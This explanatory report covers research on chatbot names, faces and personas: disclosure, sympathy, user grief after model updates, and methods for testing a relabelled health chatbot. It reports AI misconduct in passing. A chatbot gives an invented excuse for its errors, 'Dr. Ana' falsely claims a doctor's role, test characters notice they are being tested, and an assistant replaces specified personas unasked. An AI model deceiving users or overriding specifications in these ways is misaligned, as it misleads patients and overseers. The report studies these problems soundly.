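The chatbot's style changed users' willingness to share by about one point, while its picture had no significant effect overall. Replacing the cartoon person with a robot lowered willingness by 0.28 points when the chatbot was chatty, but raised it by 0.42 when the chatbot wrote like a form. Neither change was statistically significant alone, though the interaction between picture and style was (p = 0.032). Chen and colleagues suggest that a human face leads people to expect human conversation, and that they hold back when they don't get it. If so, a company can't count on a robot picture to make users share less.

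Experiments reviewed by Chen and colleagues conflict on whether people disclose more to an agent that looks human. Pickard and Roster found in 2020 that people disclosed more to an agent with no face than to one with a human-like face, but Stock and colleagues found in 2023 that people disclosed more to a chatbot that looked very human. The topic may explain part of the conflict, because people sometimes prefer to tell embarrassing things to software, which can't judge them. A patient with an embarrassing symptom might therefore tell a plain "Ana" more than a "Dr. Ana" with a doctor's portrait. This could help or harm the patient, depending partly on who else can read the messages.

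Renaming a chatbot also leaves in place other features that encourage users to share personal information, so a company could still collect just as much of it. *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025) reports on research by Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram, who asked people to imagine talking with a chatbot. People were more willing to share personal information with a chatbot that addressed them by name and referred to past conversations, although they did not trust it significantly more overall.

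### Comforting Jamie

In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labeled 20 images with a chatbot's help. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 images and the wrong one for the last eight. It then apologized and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours. Half of the participants worked with "Jamie", shown as a cartoon human silhouette, and half with "AI-Bot-002", shown as a robot. The researchers also varied how emotional the chatbot sounded and whether it used emojis.

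The researchers scored all 976 messages that participants wrote during the apology, from 1 for no emotional support to 9 for the most. Jamie received more support than AI-Bot-002, with average scores of about 2.9 and 2.4 (converted back from a log scale). Both averages are in the lowest third of the scale, which covers messages that ignore or deny the chatbot's feelings. When Jamie also used emotional language and emojis, the average was about 4.4, compared with 1.7 for the version with no human-like features.

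Participants also felt more sympathy for Jamie, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but the name and picture did not significantly increase their willingness to help with its work. The researchers also used system prompts to adapt the language model's replies to each condition, so the display was not the only thing that changed. However, fixed scripts supplied most of what the chatbot said.

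Sympathy can be useful if it leads people to correct a chatbot's mistakes. But here the excuse was invented, and people who feel sorry for a health chatbot might forgive a wrong answer they ought to report. Harvard D3, describing work by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, reports a related problem with AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. They seem to need care as well as give it, which could make them harder to leave.

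The eight wrong labels gave participants 1,952 chances to follow bad advice, about half of them with Jamie. Li and colleagues measured empathy and support, but not whether people accepted more of Jamie's mistakes. The mistakes would have been easy to spot, since most people can tell a cat from an owl and the screen displayed the correct answer after each choice. In Kulms and Kopp's experiment, reliance depended mainly on the quality of the advice, not on the agent's appearance. That may not hold for Ana's users, who often can't judge medical advice.

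### Angry customers

A human-like chatbot can make bad service feel worse. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) analyzed more than 1.5 million text entries from customers of a global telecom company. Hadi (2019), one of the researchers, reports in a summary, *Humanizing Chatbots*, that customers were generally more satisfied when the chatbot was more human-like, but those who arrived angry were much less satisfied. The team then ran four experiments, which matter because other factors could have affected customers' satisfaction in the company's records.

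Crolic and colleagues found that human-like design also lowered angry customers' opinion of the company. They attribute this to the higher expectations a human-like chatbot creates. Angry customers feel the greatest need for a good outcome and are the most ready to blame and punish someone when they don't get it.

A plainer name and picture might help these customers. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) suggests that companies could also play down a human-like chatbot's abilities, as Slack did with one that called itself "a simple bot, with only a few tricks". Either change lowers expectations but doesn't fix the customer's original problem, such as a dead phone line. If customers also complain less, the company may take longer to discover what is wrong.

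### Grief after an update

People can become attached to a chatbot and grieve when it changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-4o model with GPT-5, which reportedly seemed colder. De Freitas and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update (described in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

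The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms are not diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably more attached than the average user. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes similar grief in 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a campaign to bring back GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the model for a time.

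Replika and ChatGPT kept their names through these updates. People were upset by a change in how the chatbot talked or what it would do. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites research in which some Replika users decided that their companion was no longer the same entity, although they could still open the app and their account. Keeping a familiar name therefore doesn't prevent grief. A relabel is the opposite case, in which a familiar personality gets a new name or face, and the evidence about its effects is indirect.

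*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 events in which a company disrupted its users' relationships with an AI. It sorted the events into six types, such as shutdowns, new models and limits on use, and none of the types is a change of name or appearance. This is weak evidence that such changes rarely cause an outcry, since the paper looked for events that had upset users. But its search wasn't exhaustive, and companies may seldom rename a companion. The nearest case is Character.AI's removal of characters based on copyrighted works, but users lost the whole character.

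Do and colleagues had enough data to analyze 19 of the events, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They compared each forum with its own earlier trend and adjusted for changes in unrelated forums, such as one about movies. After a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, although the uncertainty range for the second figure narrowly included no change. If software had flagged 1% of posts as suicidal before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring this to about 1.1%. Some flags could be mistakes, because software that looks for word patterns might misread a complaint that a company had "killed" someone's companion.

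Suicidal expression rose more, by a factor of about 1.46 in the odds, when an event took away something that had supported the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation. This suggests that a rename should be one of the milder changes if the model and its memory stay the same. But the name may be part of the relationship for someone who says good night to a companion by name.

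Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that whether users feel a changed AI is still the same one depends on how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and the history they share with it. Ru expects the importance of each to vary with the relationship. A new portrait changes only the AI's looks, whereas GPT-5's colder manner changed its behavior. Studies of how people judge human identity suggest that memories and social character matter a great deal, so a companion with a new face might still feel familiar if it remembered the user's sister. The theory concerns physical robots and still needs testing.

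Changing an AI's name or look could thus cause harm even if the model stays the same, most plausibly in a companion app. The risk seems small for Ana, whose users mostly want to know about a rash. A company that has to rename a companion could warn users first. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, advance warning reduced feelings of loss when an AI interaction ended, particularly among strongly attached users. The company could also let existing users keep the old name, unless that name implies something false.

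The timing of a change probably matters too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people's reactions to losing a companion depended on whom they held responsible, how final the loss seemed, and how human they thought the companion was. Designing a companion with few human features from the start might therefore limit later grief, but removing such features after a year of conversations could itself feel like a loss.

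### Reminders that it is a machine

A company can also keep the human name and remind users that they are talking to software. This should help people who believe that a human is answering. But many users respond socially even when they know they are talking to software. Li and colleagues told all their participants that they would be working with an AI, and Jamie still received more comfort than AI-Bot-002. A reminder also wouldn't have given new information to the people who grieved when the companion app Soulmate shut down. According to Scientific American, they already knew that their companions weren't real people.

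Reminders might also hurt lonely users. Someone who confides in a chatbot because no one else will listen could take "I am not a person" to mean that no one is listening. If the reminder appears just after they have described wanting to die, they may feel rejected and stop talking. The argument for reminders is that, despite causing a little discomfort at first, they may prevent deeper dependence and encourage people to seek human company. Li's experiment can't settle this, because every participant received the same notice once, before the conversation began.

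How and when a chatbot says it is software could make a large difference. Saying so at the start of a conversation corrects a false belief before the user has revealed anything. In a crisis, giving a helpline number and staying in the conversation would help the user more than repeating that it is software. The chatbot should still answer truthfully if the user asks what it is.

### From the label to the reply

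Changing only the name or picture that users see can affect the model only through what users write, and separate experiments have measured parts of this process. Li measured how the name and picture affect users' messages, and the experiment with Sam measured how an introduction affects the length of users' answers. Neither could show how a model would normally react, because scripts fixed most or all of the replies. Blevins's ChatGPT transcripts and Lu's work on persona drift provide evidence of how users' messages affect a model's replies. But other models played the users in Lu's conversations, so Lu's results can't show whether the altered replies harmed real people.

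The effect probably shrinks along the way. In Li's experiment, the human name and picture increased the comfort in people's messages by about 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra warmth in a message makes the reply warmer by half a standard deviation. The human name and picture would then change the reply by

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.5 is invented, and the result covers only one reply. If a company replaced "Jamie" with "AI-Bot-002", conversations would probably become slightly less intimate. That might keep the model's behavior more stable with a distressed user, but the user might also say too little for the model to recognize the danger.

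### Hiding a fault or removing a false cue?

A misleading title is itself a fault, so removing it could make users safer even if the chatbot's answers are no better. Patients may, for example, take a guess more seriously because "Dr." appears beside it. Critics can object that renaming a faulty chatbot hides the faults that remain, because users, journalists and regulators see what looks like a new product and assume that the company has fixed it.

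Both arguments can be right about the same relabel, because total harm depends on how many people use the chatbot as well as on how each of them behaves. Suppose a new label makes users 10% less likely to act on a wrong answer, but also reassures the public enough to attract 20% more users. The number of people acting on wrong answers would then change by a factor of

0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

Each user would be safer, yet 8% more people would act on a wrong answer.

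The reply works only when the old cue was false or misleading. It justifies changing "Dr. Ana" to "Ana", because she was never a doctor, but not changing "Ana" to "Maria" after a run of dangerous answers, since neither name implies any qualifications. That second change would mainly make it harder for new users to find the complaints about Ana.

Catholic Answers has a good defense against the charge of concealment. It announced the change and kept the name "Justin", so anyone who looked up the chatbot could still find the story of the false absolutions.

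Keeping an old name can also hide a change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users could at least see from the new model's name that something had changed. If a company retrains a companion chatbot under the same name without telling users, they have to work out for themselves why it seems different. The maker of "Dr. Ana" could avoid both kinds of concealment by stating what the chatbot used to be called, why the title is gone, and which known faults remain.

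## How can one test whether a change of name or look worked?

A maker can test a new name or look by running the old and new versions at the same time, assigning people to them at random, and varying what users see separately from the prompt. Without these controls, if the maker of "Dr. Ana" drops the title and receives fewer complaints the next month, the cause is unclear. The new name may have helped, but so may corrected answers, different users or a newer model. Father Justin's change to a layman was an uncontrolled test of this kind.

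### Four versions of Ana

The header can read "Dr. Ana" or "Ana", and the system prompt can describe a family physician or an assistant that gives general health information. Combining each header with each prompt gives four versions, or cells. All four use the same model, tools and source material.

The display and the prompt don't match in two of the cells. The maker wouldn't want to release these versions but needs them for the test, because comparing only the original with the finished version can't show which edit made the difference.

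The maker also has to measure the model and its users separately. Brennan and Cheong describe an event platform with a male-voiced AI facilitator, where a faculty member asked whether the team could also offer a female voice. A new voice doesn't change the facilitator's behavior, so a test of the model would show no difference, but listeners might think one voice sounded more expert. The ARIA program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar division. It combines tests of the model, red-teaming (in which testers try to make the system misbehave) and field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

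Showing "Dr. Ana" to real patients again would deceive them, and in California each use of the title could be another violation. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers to seek advice for an invented patient, then tell them about the deception afterward.

### Testing the model without users

To test the model, the maker sends the same set of messages under each prompt, including ordinary health questions, emergencies, requests for prescriptions and questions about Ana's qualifications. Because the messages are fixed in advance, the display can't influence them. The maker only has to check the model's logged input to confirm that the header doesn't reach the model.

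One reply per message isn't enough, because the software draws each reply at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. But repeating a question is less informative than adding a new one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score over n questions with K replies to each:

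Var = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is how much the expected score varies from question to question, and V_within is how much replies to the same question vary. Repeating each question reduces only V_within's contribution to the standard error. In Miller's example, each reply is either right or wrong and questions of every difficulty are equally common, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. With 400 replies in total, asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while asking 20 questions 20 times each gives 6.8.

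Using the same questions under both prompts also helps, because the maker can then compare scores question by question, and hard questions add less noise. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, because that changes the behavior being tested.

The maker should also try several wordings of each prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that formatting alone changed an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid scoring often rejected correct answers that were phrased unexpectedly. When another model judged the answers, the differences between templates shrank substantially.

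However, wording can matter even when the results look stable. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from the same data under two similar prompts. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain part of the gap, but repeating one prompt would not have revealed the gap. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, since three wordings of a persona mostly had effects in the same direction, though of different sizes. If five wordings of Ana's new prompt all reduce role claims, the maker can be fairly confident that the change helps, but should report the range of effects.

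A placebo shows how much behavior would change under any new name. Here the placebo could be "Dr. Eva", which keeps the title, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If role claims fell as much under "Dr. Eva" as under "Ana", removing the title would not be the reason. Ideally the placebo would change nothing, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues say models should be robust to irrelevant details. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) similarly varies the wording, the situation and the persona's name one at a time in a simulated epidemic. The replacement name should suggest the same gender as the old one, because assigning a gender to a model could change its judgments in a 2024 study cited by Brennan and Cheong. With real users, a placebo also helps to detect novelty effects, since regular users might read more carefully for a week after any change.

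Short tests would miss persona drift, so some conversations should run for 30 turns or more. The maker could ask Ana whether she is a doctor after 1, 10 and 30 turns, using a fresh copy of the conversation each time so that an early question doesn't affect later answers. Some of the scripted users should flatter her, argue or express distress. Brennan and Cheong recommend pairing each such scenario with a calm version, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether the pressure caused the reply.

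The scoring should count specific acts, such as claiming a license or writing a prescription, as well as tone, because Ana could sound like a modest assistant and still prescribe. Most of the models that Ji and colleagues tested showed a similar gap, scoring well on the register of an assigned role but lower on reflecting its perspective.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The maker recruits 1,600 volunteers and assigns 400 to each cell. Each volunteer has one conversation. At a fixed point, the software replaces the model's answer with the same wrong recommendation in every cell. The researchers record whether Ana made a false role claim at any point and whether the volunteer followed the wrong advice.

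| Display | Prompt | False role claims | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ("Dr. Ana") | Old | 20% | 60% |
| New ("Ana") | Old | 19% | 50% |
| Old ("Dr. Ana") | New | 4% | 58% |
| New ("Ana") | New | 4% | 47% |

The main effect of the display is its average effect across the two prompts. For role claims, this is

½ × [(19 − 20) + (4 − 4)] = −0.5 percentage points.

The main effect of the prompt is its average effect across the two displays:

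½ × [(4 − 20) + (4 − 19)] = −15.5 percentage points.

Both have the same standard error, which depends on the proportion p in each of the four cells:

SE = ½ × √(Σ p(1 − p) / 400) ≈ 1.56 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.1 points, on either side of the estimate. The same calculation for following wrong advice gives a standard error of 2.48 points and a margin of about 4.9 points.

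| Change | Effect on false role claims (95% interval) | Effect on following wrong advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New display | −0.5 (−3.6 to +2.6) | −10.5 (−15.4 to −5.6) |
| New prompt | −15.5 (−18.6 to −12.4) | −2.5 (−7.4 to +2.4) |

The new prompt eliminated most of the false claims, and the new display made people less likely to follow wrong advice. If the maker had tested only the first and last cells, it would have seen both improvements and might have credited the prompt with both. The problem was still not solved, because Ana made a false claim in 16 of the 400 conversations in the final version, and almost half of the volunteers still followed the wrong advice.

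The display reduced following by 10 points with the old prompt and by 11 with the new one. The 95% interval for that one-point difference is about ±9.7 points, so a test of this size could detect only a large interaction between display and prompt.

These intervals assume 400 different people in each cell. If 40 people had ten conversations each, the results would be less precise, because a trusting person tends to be trusting every time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

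DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With ten conversations per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 400 conversations count as about 143 independent ones. The margin of error for the effect on following would widen from 4.9 to 8.1 points.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

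The example counts only wrong advice, so it can't show whether the new display made people better at spotting errors or just warier of everything Ana told them. If they also followed right advice 10.5 points less often, they had probably become warier. If they followed right advice as often as before, they had become better at spotting errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction between how often people follow an AI and how well they tell its good advice from its bad.

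An overall accuracy score can hide a drop in how often people reject wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both. People who saw everything made more correct decisions than those who saw only the overall verdict (66.9% compared with 61.8%), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% of the time compared with 43.8%).

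The total improved because people accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and right advice was three times as common. The drop in how often people rejected wrong advice was not statistically significant across the four displays, but it was significant when Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts with everyone who did not.

Someone who agrees with right advice may also have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide, see the advice and then decide again. They calculate two rates:

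relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right answers that met wrong advice

A person who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In one experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%, so people mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance to 39% and did not significantly change relative self-reliance.

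Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure like this one, with two or more steps. But in a test of Ana, answering first may make volunteers think harder than a worried parent would at night, and many users have no initial answer about a dose. The maker could run the test both with and without the initial question.

Reliance is also harder to define with chatbots because a user may accept part of a reply, or change their mind gradually over many turns, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They recommend planting errors, recording whether people verify claims, and measuring outcomes, sometimes days or weeks later. Ana's maker could record whether volunteers looked up the dose and whether the invented patient ended up with the right care. A label that led people to check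 more would be better than one that led them to reject everything. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the AI less, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### When a test finds no difference

In the worked example, the new prompt had no statistically significant effect on following wrong advice. Reporting that it had no effect would be a mistake, because the interval includes a fall of seven points. When an effect is too small for their experiment to detect, Mishra and colleagues treat the result as a limit on the effect's size, "not as evidence of absence".

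To show that an effect is negligible, the maker needs an equivalence test. It first chooses the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower limit. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out an effect above the upper limit, and the other whether they rule out an effect below the lower limit. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the effect is practically negligible. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval falls entirely inside the limits.

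Suppose the maker decided beforehand that a change of less than five points in either direction wouldn't matter. The display's effect on role claims has a 90% interval of −3.1 to +2.1, which is entirely between −5 and +5, so the maker can call the effect negligible. The prompt's effect on following wrong advice has an interval of −6.6 to +1.6, which extends below −5, so the result is inconclusive and the maker needs more volunteers to settle it.

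The choice of limits can decide the outcome. With limits of three points, even the display's effect on role claims would narrowly fail the test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) therefore recommends setting the limits in advance. They should depend on the harm at stake. Five points could be reasonable when the outcome is following harmless but useless advice, but would be far too wide when it is a fatal overdose.

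### When nothing goes wrong

After another edit to the prompt, Ana might make no false role claims in 400 conversations. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is π, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to 0.05 to find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

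π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 400 conversations, the limit is about 0.75%. If people then had a million conversations with Ana, up to 7,500 could include a false claim. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the maker would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of 400 conversations would miss the problem about two-thirds of the time.

The approximation works for samples larger than about 30. For one trial, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%. Only one refusal by the lay Justin to hear a confession has been published, and that is compatible with almost any rate of false absolutions.

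The 3/n rule comes from medicine, where researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a program searches Ana's replies only for the word "doctor", it will miss "I've prescribed this for years". The conversations must also be independent and resemble real use, because four hundred replies to one question support a limit for that question only.

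### Seventeen characters on one system

Brennan and Cheong's November 2026 testbed uses some of these controls. Its 17 characters share the same model, tools, memory settings and chat interface, and differ only in the written description of who they are. The researchers gave each character 15 prompts covering six kinds of situation, such as emotional support and ethical judgment. A separate set of questions tested whether the characters were honest, including about being an AI, and whether they gave in to flattery or pressure.

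The characters agreed on facts and on the core of their advice, but some answers were more complete than others. Asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character described as an advanced physics student volunteered that computers using floating-point arithmetic get a slightly different result. In a health chatbot, such an omission could matter more than an error of style. Two versions of Ana could both correctly recommend a painkiller, but only one might mention that it is dangerous with alcohol. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong would score them equally.

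However, the researchers asked each character each question only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the persona from chance. If every character had the same one in 17 chance of mentioning floating-point arithmetic, exactly one of them would do so about 38% of the time. That character would usually not be the physics student, so the fact that it was is some evidence that the persona mattered, but a single reply can't establish it.

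Each character also answered all the questions in one continuous conversation, so earlier questions could affect later answers. Many characters noticed that they were being tested, and more so as the conversation went on; a skeptical one called it a "lightning round". If Ana noticed a test, she might avoid role claims that she would make to a patient. Brennan and Cheong now start a new session for each question and repeat each question several times. The testbed had no human participants, so it covers only the model's half of the four-cell test.

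Their work also found a problem that can occur after testing. They had built a separate system in which six personas searched an archive of about 6,900 documents. When they moved it to a new development environment, three of the personas were replaced by three that nobody had specified, apparently written by an AI assistant in that environment. Ana's maker should therefore compare the prompt that the live system sends with the one it tested, because a software update could restore the old "Dr. Ana" prompt while the header still shows "Ana".
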